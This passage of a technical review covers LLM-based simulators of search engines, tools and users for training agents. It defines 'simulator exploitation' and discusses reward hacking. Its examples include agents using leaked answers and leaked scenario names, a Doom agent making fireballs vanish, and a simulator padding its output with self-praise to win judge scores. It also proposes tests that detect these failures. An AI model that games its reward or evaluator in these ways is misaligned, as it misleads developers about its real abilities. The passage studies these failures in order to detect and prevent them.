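| Environment | Tasks | Next response predicted exactly | Consistency ratio |
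|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld | Simple science experiments | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld | Text adventure games | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | Finding and buying products | 79.1% | 67% |

Exact wording is again a poor guide to how reliable a simulator is over a whole task. The simulator matched WebShop's responses word for word more often than TextWorld's, but it was much less reliable over whole tasks in WebShop. Different wordings can describe the same situation in TextWorld, so many of the inexact predictions there were probably harmless.

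WebShop is the closest of the four to web search, because the agent types queries and gets lists of products. The ratio there ranged from 16% for GPT-4o-mini to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was 56% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o completed 29.4% of the tasks in the real WebShop and 17.4% in the simulator, and the actions it chose in the simulator succeeded 16.5% of the time when replayed in the real one. Most of the loss therefore occurred inside the simulator, where GPT-4o failed tasks it could otherwise have completed. An agent training there would often get no reward for sensible actions.

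Li and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the variety of the search results, which the simulator could not reproduce accurately. When they began each attempt with real search results and let the simulator continue, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The simulator could apparently handle the rest of a shopping task once it had a real list of products.

This is encouraging for tasks that depend on one search. In a long investigation, though, the agent keeps sending new queries, and real results for the first query do little to help the simulator answer the twentieth. Supplying real results for every query would solve this but bring back the cost of live search.

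The household and science simulators also had the advantage of prompts that described the whole environment at the start, including the contents of closed cupboards. No web simulator can be given such a complete description. More training data helped the simulators less in simple environments than in open-ended ones. Accuracy in the three structured environments levelled off at about 20,000 recorded sessions, while accuracy in WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000. In a fifth environment, which imitates a wide range of online software services, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples.

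### Getting worse with each turn

Deshpande compared two kinds of simulator at different points in a session. An *autoregressive* model, the usual kind of language model, writes from left to right. A *masked diffusion* model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, so it can use words later in a response to choose earlier ones. This could help keep different parts of a response consistent.

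| Type of simulator | State checks passed, turns 1–5 | State checks passed, after turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Autoregressive | 96.1% | 89.4% |

Failures became more than two and a half times as common with both types. Deshpande concludes that the drift is limited, and doesn't claim that diffusion models stay more coherent over long sessions.

Even with pass rates around 90%, a long search gives the simulator many chances to fail. If each turn passed independently, 25 turns in a row would pass 37% of the time at the autoregressive model's early rate and 6% of the time at its later rate. Failures probably come in clusters, which would make unbroken runs more common than this, and a failed check doesn't necessarily ruin the agent's search.

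Giving the simulator its earlier responses helps it avoid contradictions, but can also make mistakes persist. People who reviewed the diffusion model's output found that after one tool error, it tended to keep returning the same kind of error. A search simulator with access to its history could similarly follow one page of useless results with another because that fits the pattern so far.

### Unfamiliar situations

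A simulator is most reliable in situations like those it was trained on, and a long search is more likely to go beyond them. In their survey, Li and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy *hallucination drift*. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it keeps changing what the agent does, so a simulator that works well at the start of training may work less well later.

The experiments in *From Word to World* support this. The simulators had learned from GPT-4o's sessions and were often less reliable with weaker agents, whose actions were less like GPT-4o's. When Li and colleagues trained a SciWorld simulator on the sessions of four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone, the consistency ratio rose from 49% to 81% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four. However, the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 75%.

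The survey describes several ways to limit the drift. Developers can keep the environment's state in a database, so that the simulator looks up facts instead of remembering them, or they can restrict the kinds of response the simulator can give. They can also retrain the simulator alongside the agent, using some real sessions. For a search engine, a database of facts would come close to a stored document collection, and restricting the responses is difficult because a query can be about anything. The survey concludes that keeping a free-form simulator accurate while an agent explores is still an open problem.

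Retrieved text improves a simulation for only a few steps. The survey cites R-WoM, a system that gives the simulating model relevant tutorials before it predicts the results of several actions on a computer. The predictions were useful for up to three steps and got worse after that.

Agents can still learn from an inaccurate simulator. After training with Deshpande's diffusion simulator, a 1.2-billion-parameter agent completed 53.6% of ALFWorld's household tasks, up from 5.7%, although the simulator had not been trained on ALFWorld. The survey also reports that, in one case, agents trained on simulated office software did better than agents trained on the real software. But household and office tasks depend much less on outside facts than a long search does.

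## How an agent can exploit a simulated search engine

An inaccurate simulator can leave an agent poorly prepared for real search. It can also reward the agent for behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong, so the agent's reward rises in training while it gets worse at its intended task.

### What counts as exploitation

Let J<sub>sim</sub>(π) be the average reward of a policy π with the simulator, and J<sub>real</sub>(π) its average reward with a real search engine, on the same questions and with the same scoring rule. A change from policy π to policy π′ is *simulator exploitation* if

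J<sub>sim</sub>(π′) > J<sub>sim</sub>(π) and J<sub>real</sub>(π′) < J<sub>real</sub>(π)

The definition of exploitation compares two policies, whereas the sim-to-real gap describes only one. Suppose a simulator is 20 points easier than Google for every agent. The gap is large, but an agent can't exploit it, because any change that raises its score with the simulator raises its score with Google equally. Exploitation can also happen while the gap shrinks. If an agent's score rises from 0.40 to 0.50 with the simulator but falls from 0.60 to 0.50 with Google, the gap closes even though the agent has become worse at real search.

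Gaming the answer metric is a separate problem from exploiting the simulator. In their preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues saw overlong answers earn undeserved reward. The fault was in the scoring, so those answers would have earned the same reward if Google had supplied the search results. A better scoring rule would not stop a simulator from giving away answers.

### Why a small average error is little protection

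Developers usually measure a simulator's accuracy on actions from recorded sessions, but training changes which actions the agent takes. The agent does more of whatever earns a high reward, and a reward may be high because the simulator made an error in the agent's favour.

Suppose an agent has 100 ways of wording its queries and uses them equally often. With 99 of them, it succeeds half the time both in the simulator and on Google. With the last one, it succeeds 30% of the time on Google but 90% of the time in the simulator. On average, the simulator overstates the agent's success rate by only 0.6 percentage points, which would look excellent in a test.

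ZeroSearch's training objective includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under such an objective multiplies each option's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The flawed wording's average reward in the simulator is 0.4 higher than the others', so its odds are multiplied by exp(0.4/β). The values of β below are only for illustration.

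| | Use of the flawed wording | Success in the simulator | Success on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.1 | 36% | 64% | 43% |
| β = 0.05 | 97% | 89% | 31% |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but it also limits what the agent can learn.

The agent has to come across the flawed wording before training can strengthen it. A frozen simulator gives it many chances to do so, because the simulator's flaws stay the same for the whole run, and a ZeroSearch run includes 64,000 rollouts.

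Errors are most likely where the simulator had little training data. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, illustrate this with an agent in a simulated maze that reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. They propose showing people two simulated sequences and asking which is more realistic, focusing on situations where the simulator is least certain. Asking which sequence is more successful could reinforce the errors, since people might choose the one that goes through the wall.

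With 1,600 such comparisons, apparently judged by a program instead of people, the accuracy of a model of a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. The method would be harder to apply to search, because most people can't tell whether a search result contains an invented birthplace, whereas anyone can see that walking through a wall is impossible.

### The agent that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example of exploitation. Its agent played a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

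Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained a neural network on these recordings to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained the agent entirely inside this learned version of the game and tested it in the real one.

In the first experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game.

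Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the agent could do this. The agent's play took it into situations unlike those in the recordings, and the network's predictions were unreliable in those situations. The agent also received the network's hidden state (the internal numbers behind its predictions) and could learn to manipulate it. A search agent sees only the text of the results, which should make the simulator's errors harder to find.

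To fix this, they made the learned game more random by raising its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the network produces less likely outcomes. The table gives average survival times over 100 games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
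| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent got a nearly perfect score in the learned game but did no better than random play in the real one. This probably isn't exploitation, although it looks like the clearest case in the table. At that temperature, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to exploit or learn. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, although Ha and Schmidhuber don't report separate scores for them.

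The table shows that a simulated score can be misleading. The agent that did best in the real game had a middling score of 918 in the learned simulation. Raising the temperature from 1.15 to 1.30 lowered both scores because the simulation became too hard to learn from.

### A proof that imperfect simulators are exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, proves that exploitation is possible with almost any imperfect simulator. It calls two models of an environment exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under one model but lower under the other. This matches the definition above when one model is the simulator and the other is the real environment.

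The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations and at least two actions, and a reward counts for less the later it comes.
- Neither model gives every policy the same average reward.
- The two models don't rank all policies identically.
- The set of available policies contains an *open* set, which means at least one policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the probabilities of its actions.

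Under these assumptions, the two models always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is true however small the simulator's error is, unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly. Such pairs exist even among policies close to the best possible one.

The proof compares two gradients for each policy, one for the simulator and one for the real environment. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its average reward fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises the simulated reward and lowers the real one, and the policies before and after that change are the pair. If they point in the same direction for every policy, the simulator and the real environment must rank all policies identically, which the third assumption rules out.

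A language model doesn't strictly satisfy the fourth assumption. It has far fewer weights than there are texts it could be asked to continue, so it can't adjust each probability independently. But the first half of the proof still works if we take the gradients over the model's weights, and with billions of weights, the two gradients are very unlikely to line up exactly.

For a frozen simulator, the theorem implies that opportunities for exploitation exist from the start and that nothing removes them during training. It doesn't imply that training will find them. Training moves the policy along the simulator's gradient, *g*<sub>sim</sub>, and a small step of this kind changes the real reward by approximately

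η × |*g*<sub>sim</sub>| × |*g*<sub>real</sub>| × cos θ

where η is the learning rate and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The real reward falls only if the angle is more than 90 degrees. Early in training, the angle is probably well below that, because learning to write queries in the right format and read the results helps with any search engine. Once the agent has learned this, more of the remaining reward may come from the simulator's errors. An agent can therefore improve at real search for a long time before it starts to get worse.

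The paper also works out when any reversal must be small. Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at every step, and let δ be the largest difference between the simulator's probabilities and the real ones for what happens next. The two models can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than a margin *m* in each direction as long as the effective length of the task is at most

H = [ (1 + *m*) + √( (1 − *m*)² + 4*m*/δ ) ] / 2

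With *m* = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, this safe length is 2.8 steps. Making the simulator ten times as accurate, with δ = 0.002, increases it to only 7.6 steps.

A search agent usually earns its reward once, at the end, so the error bound *T*ε for a search of *T* turns is easier to apply. The bound holds for the policies before and after a change, so the simulated gain plus the real loss is at most 2*T*ε. With five searches and ε = 0.02, a change that gains 0.05 in the simulator can lose at most 0.15 on real search.

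However, ε is the worst error over all possible queries. If the simulator's prompt contains the answer, the simulator can return it nearly every time for a query that should find nothing. This makes ε close to 1, so the bound no longer limits the loss.

### Where a simulated search engine is vulnerable

The most obvious weakness in ZeroSearch is that the simulator's prompt contains the question and the correct answer. For the question about the original nickname of the type of plane used on KLM Flight 861, an agent could search for just "plane nickname". Google would probably return nicknames for many different aircraft. But the simulator's prompt includes the full question and the answer "Jumbo Jet", so under the "useful" label it could easily return five results about the Jumbo Jet.

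If the agent then answers correctly, the update makes it more likely to repeat the vague query as well as the answer, even though it never had to find out what type of plane it was. Breaking a question into steps is one of the main skills that multi-hop questions are meant to train, and answer leakage lets the agent earn the reward without using that skill.

Evidence from other settings suggests that agents use leaks when they find them. In *CausalGame* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, agents were supposed to investigate simulated scenarios by experiment. Some of their reports were suspiciously well informed, and the developers discovered that the interface revealed the scenario's hidden name. One agent worked out the catch in its scenario from the name of a single data field, without using any data it had collected. The developers then masked the name. These agents were being tested,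 not trained, so no training update strengthened the habit. Some search simulators try to prevent leaks. The one in *Qwen-AgentWorld* checks in its reasoning whether a query is related to the answer before it writes any results.

An agent might also exploit the simulator by putting guesses in its queries. For example, an agent looking for Vincent Novello's birthplace could search for "Vincent Novello born in Edinburgh". If the simulator uses the answer in its prompt to confirm right guesses and correct wrong ones, the agent can try a few candidates without finding evidence for any of them. If the simulator instead confirms the wrong guess, the agent answers Edinburgh and gets no reward, so it can't exploit this error. On Google, a query with a wrong guess in it is more likely to return pages about the wrong place.

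The "useful" and "noisy" labels could also give the agent cues that don't exist on the real web. The simulator learned to write both kinds of document on command, and the two kinds may differ in ways unrelated to their content, such as length or the number of broken words. An agent could learn to trust results that look like the useful kind and ignore the rest. The mislabelled examples in the simulator's training data would reduce any such difference, and Sun and colleagues don't report whether one exists.

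The agent could also use such cues to decide when to repeat a query. If each search has a 25% chance of getting the "useful" label, three tries give a 1 − 0.75³ = 58% chance of getting it at least once, whereas Google would usually return much the same page each time.

### One model as simulator and judge

ZeroSearch at least computes its reward with a fixed formula and a stored answer. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia-RL, which is designed for agents that use software tools. In Simia-RL, OpenAI's o4-mini writes the tools' responses and also determines the reward at the end, which is 1 if it judges that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.

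If the same model simulates the tools and judges the agent, errors that would otherwise be harmless could be rewarded. Suppose an agent sends an email to an address that doesn't exist, and the simulator reports that the message was sent. The transcript then shows a successful email, and the model may well award the point when it judges the transcript. A real email system would have returned an error, and a check of the recipient's inbox would have found nothing. The agent can also be rewarded for wrong guesses that the simulator confirms, because there is no independent answer to check them against.

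The published results don't show this happening. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on office tasks that use one application, then tested it on real tasks that use two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

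The agent trained in the simulator did best on both kinds of task. Judging by the scores, there were only about 50 tasks of each kind, so its lead over the agent trained in the real environment was two or three tasks on each. That is too little to show that the simulator was better, but serious exploitation would probably have lowered the scores noticeably. Training also lasted only 64 steps, which left the agent little time to find errors in the simulator.

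Li and colleagues attribute the simulator's advantage to more helpful feedback. When an action failed, the real software gave a fixed error message, while the simulator explained the problem, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break. These explanations helped here, but an agent could come to depend on them even though the real software never gives them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated responses may differ systematically from those in real use.

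### One vague query or two careful ones

A simple example shows how ordinary training could lead an agent to exploit a simulated search engine. Suppose each simulated search has a 75% chance of returning useful results, and two agents try to answer a two-hop question. The careful agent sends one query for each hop and needs useful results both times. The vague agent sends one loose query, and the simulator leaks the answer whenever the results are useful.

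| | In the simulator | On real search |
|---|---|---|
| One vague query | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Two careful queries | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 | 0.60 |

The figures for real search are assumptions. Switching from careful to vague queries raises the simulated reward by 0.19 and lowers the real one by 0.40, so the agent appears to improve during training as it sends more vague queries. An agent that sends the vague query half the time scores 0.66 in the simulator and 0.40 on real search.

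A developer who checked the simulator before training might find nothing wrong, because the careful agent scores 0.56 in the simulator and 0.60 on real search. These scores suggest that the simulator is accurate, or even slightly too hard.

The example assumes that the simulator always leaks the answer under the "useful" label. Let *u* be the chance of useful results and ℓ the chance that a vague query then gets the answer. The vague query succeeds with probability *u*ℓ and the careful pair with probability *u*², so the vague query pays better when

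ℓ > *u*

With *u* = 0.75, the simulator would have to leak the answer more than three quarters of the time for the shortcut to beat a careful search. By the end of ZeroSearch's 7-billion-parameter run, *u* has fallen to 0.25, and a leak rate of just over one quarter would be enough. The rising noise makes the shortcut more attractive relative to a careful search, because each extra query risks a bad result.

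The numbers change if both agents can make up to four searches and recognise when one has failed. The vague agent then needs one useful result in four attempts, and the careful agent needs two.

| Chance of useful results | Vague agent, up to four searches | Careful agent, up to four searches |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.26 |

Retries nearly remove the incentive to be vague when most results are useful, but when most are noisy, the vague agent leads by 0.42, more than twice its lead in the original example. The risk would therefore be greatest late in training, after the agent had learned to search properly.

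### A simulated customer

The closest measured case involves a simulated user instead of a search engine. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu, trained agents for tasks such as changing an order or booking a trip. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and edits a database. The reward depends on whether the database ends up in the correct state, so the agent can't earn it just by sounding convincing.

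The prompt for the model that plays the customer describes what the customer wants, much as the prompt in ZeroSearch contains the answer. Zeng and colleagues worried that an agent could learn to phrase its questions to get extra hints or unusually helpful replies from that particular model.

To test this, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's temperature to 0.1 in one run, which made its replies predictable, and to 1.0 in the other. They then tested both agents at different stages of training, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1.

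The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training and reached them sooner. Higher rewards alone don't prove exploitation, because a predictable customer may be easier to deal with. Changing the customer gave stronger evidence. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

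If we treat GPT-4.1 as the real environment, the later part of the first run fits the definition of exploitation. As expected, the agent also improved with both customers before the two scores diverged. But Zeng and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of scores or repeated runs. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment shows that the agent had become too specialised for one model, but not how it would have done with people.

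Raising the temperature helped in both *Doom* and customer service, but it is less suitable for search. A customer can phrase a request in many ways without saying anything false, but a simulated search engine with more randomness is likely to invent more facts and contradict itself more often. The answer would also still be in its prompt, so it could leak the answer in more varied wording.

### Can an agent predict its simulator?

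*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting result. The study tested whether a language model would find loopholes when trained to write strategies for scoring points under simulated regulations, such as rules on insider trading or tax. A frozen copy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked out the consequences of each strategy and scored them. As in Simia-RL, one model was both simulator and judge, so the trained model might have been exploiting biases in Gemini's scoring rather than loopholes in the rules.

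Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of strategies that the policy had generated in response to the same prompt. In each pair, only one strategy had scored points. They prompted the policy model to pick the strategy that would score higher, then repeated the test with the order reversed. It was right in 53.7% of the 882 answers, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful strategy came first and 41.5% when it came second, so the model tended to pick whichever strategy came first. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loopholes were not simply a product of gaming the simulator.

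The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a policy can exploit its simulator without being able to predict it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, whether or not the model can recognise or explain the reason. For example, the agent that put out fireballs had only 1,088 parameters and no language, so it could not have answered a question about its learned game.

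Training was also very short, with 60 rollouts for each set of regulations, and it isn't clear whether Liu and colleagues questioned the model before or after training. A model that had hardly begun to exploit the simulator would do badly on this test even if it would have learned to exploit it with longer training.

More reassuringly, they found that in the simulations based on real regulations, about 91% of the successful strategies matched a loophole that regulators later closed, so the policy was mostly finding weaknesses in the rules rather than quirks of Gemini. But the simulations were built around those loopholes, so this result doesn't show what would happen where the simulator's own errors are the easiest weaknesses to exploit.

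### The evidence from ZeroSearch

No published experiment appears to show an agent exploiting a simulated search engine. The risk is inferred from the theory, the design of simulators such as ZeroSearch's, and what happened with simulated games and customers.

In ZeroSearch's own tests, its agents did about as well on Google as agents trained on real search. If training had pushed ZeroSearch's agents all the way to vague queries, as in the example above, their scores on multi-hop questions should have been far lower. The released agent's low score in the test by Wan and colleagues more likely came from a mismatch in format.

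Several features of ZeroSearch may have protected it. Many of its training questions have only one hop, so the agent has no intermediate step to skip. For the Qwen models, nearly all results are useful early in training, when one query has little advantage over two. Sun and colleagues also describe fairly short runs of 200 steps, while the decline in *LOGIGEN* began after 600 or more, although the amount of training per step differs between the two systems.

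Final scores can still hide a small loss. An agent that gained 25 points by learning to use a search engine and then lost 3 by learning bad habits would look like a success.

In the Clara Novello rollout, the agent began by searching for almost the whole question at once, which is the kind of query a leaky simulator would reward. A single example is weak evidence, though, and an agent that had never trained with a simulator might well have started the same way.

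### Tests that would reveal exploitation

A developer could check for exploitation by saving copies of the agent throughout training and testing each one outside its usual simulator. If the training reward keeps rising while performance outside the simulator falls, the agent may be exploiting the simulator. A single test at the end can't distinguish exploitation from an ordinary sim-to-real gap, because it doesn't show whether the agent performed better earlier in training.

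A developer can test whether an agent exploits its simulator by changing the simulator. The simplest version repeats the *LOGIGEN* experiment with a different language model writing the search results. The second simulator should also have a different prompt, because if both prompts contain the answer, both simulators may leak it, and an agent that relies on leaks will do well with either. Removing the answer from the prompt would expose this reliance, but it would also make the search results less accurate. The developer would therefore need to run the same test on an agent trained with real search, to see how much of the drop in performance comes from less accurate search results.

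To test for leaks, the developer could replace "Jumbo Jet" in the simulator's prompt with an invented nickname such as "Silver Heron". Neither the agent nor the simulator could already know the false name, so if it appears in the results, it came from the prompt. The simulator is following its instructions if it returns the name for a precise query about the aircraft's nickname, but if it returns the name for "plane nickname", it is leaking the answer. If the agent gets the false name earlier and with less detailed queries as training goes on, it is learning to exploit the leak.

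*SafeSearch* (2025) uses a similar technique to measure how easily false information misleads an agent. It adds one generated, unreliable website to the real results of the agent's first search, then has a language model judge whether the agent's final response was compromised. The test proposed here would instead measure how the agent's queries get information out of the simulator, so the final answer matters less than the query that came before the leak.

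To detect whether an agent is exploiting the simulator, the developer could send queries from each saved copy of the agent to Google and check whether the results contain the information needed for the next step. If the queries work less well on Google while the simulated reward rises, the agent is exploiting the simulator. This test would detect bad search habits even on questions the agent can answer from memory.

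It would also be cheap. Sending two queries for each of 500 questions at ten stages of training would take 10,000 queries. That would cost about $92 at the price in Sun and colleagues' estimate, and a cheaper provider might charge $7. The main complication is that an agent's second query depends on the results of its first. The developer should either score only the first queries or let the agent carry out the whole search on Google.

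Google's results also change between tests, which could be mistaken for a change in the agent. *EnvSimBench*, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by checking simulated software against executable programs, which give a fixed reference response for each action in a given state. Live search has no fixed reference, so a developer would need to send the queries from all ten stages at about the same time or use a stored collection of documents that doesn't change.

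## Simulators that withhold the answer or invent a fictional world

ZeroSearch puts the correct answer in its simulator's prompt, and only the "useful" or "noisy" label determines whether the simulator reveals it. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, published by Alibaba in June 2026, describes a simulator with much stricter instructions, which require it to make the answer take effort to find. In the search experiments, the answer exists only in an invented world.

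### Training a model to predict responses

The Qwen-AgentWorld simulator comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and each simulates seven kinds of environment, including search. Its training data comes from more than 10 million recordings of agents acting in real environments. The model reads a recording up to one of the agent's actions and learns to produce the environment's response. Developers mask this text from the update when they train search agents.

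Training begins with *continued pre-training*, which is ordinary next-word prediction on the recordings and on texts about law, medicine, finance, current affairs and other subjects. Many tool responses do little more than repeat the request, and copying them teaches the model almost nothing. Zuo and colleagues detect these partly by their novelty:

novelty = different words in the response that the action lacks / all different words in the response

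A response that is longer than the action and at least 60% novel counts in full. If the response mostly echoes the action and is less than 30% novel, only 5% of its words count. Search results are nearly always novel. For example, when a three-word query returns a page with 100 different words, the novelty is at least 97%.

The next stage is fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, so that the simulator works out what the action requires before it responds. A general-purpose model made three attempts at each of 10,250 predictions, and a judge model chose the best. Zuo and colleagues discarded the chosen attempts that were still weak, which left 7,094 examples, 1,042 of them for search.

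The final stage is reinforcement learning. A judge model compares each simulated response with the real one and gives it the same five ratings as in AgentWorldBench, each from 1 to 5. The reward is five times the average rating, so it ranges from 5 to 25. For some examples, a program also checks whether the response is correct and gives either 0 or 25. The judge's ratings count nine times as much as the programs' checks.

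Zuo and colleagues also tried asking the judge whether a response could have come from a real environment. The simulator barely improved, because the judge too often rejected responses that were almost identical to real ones.

### Self-praise in the simulator's output

During reinforcement learning, the simulator learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its responses, or by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Developers worry about this kind of reward hacking in agents, but here it affects the simulator that the agents will learn from. An agent that practises with a booking tool that always reports that its results are correct has little reason to check them.

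Zuo and colleagues respond in three ways. They use the checking programs, which praise can't influence, to tie part of the reward to correctness. They also have the judge sort the content by type and require an exact match where only one response is right, such as the text of a known file, so praise adds no reward there. Finally, a program extracts the simulated response so that the judge doesn't see the simulator's reasoning.

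The simulator had put praise for itself in the response, so hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the praise. Sorting the content probably helps least with search, since few search results have only one right form. The search judge's prompt in the published benchmark doesn't include this step, but it does tell the judge to penalise facts that contradict the real results. Zuo and colleagues don't report how often the simulator praised itself before or after the changes.

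The reward can also be computed without a judge. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses a separate model to convert the simulated and real responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and bases the reward on how close the two lists are. In the paper's experiments, this method was less open to reward hacking than a judge. But Li and colleagues point out in their survey that a response can be close in meaning to the real one and still lead the agent to a different decision.

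### Instructions to hold back the answer

Every search recording used to train the simulator comes with an instruction that contains the question, the reference answer and a rule against revealing that answer. This trains the simulator to keep the answer out of results for unrelated queries, even when the answer is in its instruction.

The instructions for training agents are stricter. The simulator may return only information relevant to the current query, and its snippets must "tease information without fully answering". Each results page mixes highly relevant, moderately relevant and background results. The agent has to open a page with a second tool to get the missing details, and the simulator also generates that page.

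With these instructions, the query "plane nickname" from the KLM example should no longer return five results about the Jumbo Jet. A precise query should get the agent closer to the answer than a vague one, so the agent has a stronger incentive to search well than it does with ZeroSearch's labels.

All this depends on the simulator following its instructions, which it does imperfectly. Zuo and colleagues tested this with programs that check whether a response obeys an explicit instruction, such as to withhold intermediate information. The larger simulator passed 56.1% of the search tests. The same model had passed 59.8% before it was trained as a simulator, so the training didn't help and may have hurt. The smaller model improved from 33.3% to 37.1% with training, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.2%. The tests also cover instructions unrelated to leaks, and Zuo and colleagues don't report how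 often the simulator leaked answers while agents were training with it.

### How the fictional worlds are built

Zuo and colleagues built about 1,000 fictional worlds for search training. Each one rests on a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, which a group of cooperating language models produces in several steps:

1. Collect real documents about a subject and use them to design the tables of a fictional database.
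2. Have a language model fill in the rows.
3. Run database queries to extract answers.
4. Write a natural-language question for each answer.

One world contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but fictional models. The pipeline might query the world's database for one brand's phones and their prices, store the table as the correct answer, and then write a question that the table answers. The answer is correct by construction because the question is written to fit it.

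Automated checks confirm that the invented facts follow realistic patterns, such as plausible prices, and that nobody could find them by searching the real web. During training, the simulator extends the world as the agent explores it. Another example starts from a description in which 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator writes population records and news articles to match.

One reason to use a fictional world is that the agent can't answer questions about it from memory, as it often can with question sets such as TriviaQA. It has to search to earn the reward.

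The other reason is to keep the agent from learning invented facts as true, as it might from a simulator that imitates Google. Zuo and colleagues argue that this can't happen when the facts have no real counterpart. The argument is strongest for people and places that don't exist. A false ranking of real phone brands could still influence what the agent says about those brands, and Zuo and colleagues don't report testing their trained agents for this.

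A fictional world is also easier to simulate, because the simulator doesn't need knowledge of what is on the web. Its responses only have to be consistent with the starting description and with its own earlier responses, which it can read. Fiction also avoids the problem in the Tour de France example, where an invented winner could contradict a stored answer from the real world.

Contradictions are still possible. Zuo and colleagues say that the simulator works from a compact description, but they don't explain how much of the database the description includes. The simulator has to make up anything the description leaves out, and in a long search it can forget what it made up. In their tests of consistency with earlier responses, the larger simulator passed 61.8% of the search cases.

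### Results on the real web

Zuo and colleagues tested the trained agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent gathers information from the real web and arranges it in a table. Item F1 scores individual cells and row F1 scores whole rows. If an agent returns a table of ten rows and five columns with one mistake in each of five rows, 90% of the cells are right but only half of the rows are.

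| Agent | Item F1 before | Item F1 after | Row F1 before | Row F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 34.02 | 50.31 | 13.72 | 24.21 |
| 397 billion parameters | 70.11 | 73.98 | 45.69 | 51.74 |

The gain for the smaller agent is too large to be chance. These agents never used a real search engine during this training, so practice in invented worlds improved their searching on the real web. WideSearch is also a stricter test of searching than the question sets in the ZeroSearch experiments, because few models could fill in a large table from memory.

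For comparison, Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller agent on live search. Over the first 60 steps, it reached an item F1 of 45.6, while the agent trained in simulation reached 50.3. This 4.7-point lead is less certain than the overall gain. If the standard deviation of scores across tasks is 30 points, which is only a guess, the difference between two averages over 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points. Zuo and colleagues also report only one run of each kind.

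The two agents also can't have trained on the same questions, because the fictional facts aren't on the real web and an agent using live search would have failed every question about them. Zuo and colleagues don't describe the questions they used for live search. The simulated questions may simply have been more like WideSearch's, since both ask for information that fits in a table.

In another experiment, they trained the same kind of 35-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to predict how environments respond, with no searching and no tool calls. Its item F1 on WideSearch rose 12.79 points, from 33.38 to 46.17, which is almost 80% of the 16.29 points that the other agent gained by practising in fictional worlds. The prediction training included real search results, so the model may have learned what to expect from a search engine. Even so, much of the improvement on WideSearch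 seems possible without any practice at searching, which raises doubt about what the other agent learned from its practice.

### Simulation without control instructions

Zuo and colleagues used the withholding instructions from the start in their search experiments, so they had no search agent trained without them for comparison. They did make this comparison for agents that use software tools, where the control instructions made the simulator produce occasional errors, split results over several pages, or leave out intermediate results. The table gives the percentage of real tasks that the 35-billion-parameter agent completed.

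| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Without the instructions, the agent got slightly worse on one benchmark and slightly better on MCPMark. The gain on MCPMark was about four of its 127 tasks, compared with about sixteen when the instructions were included.

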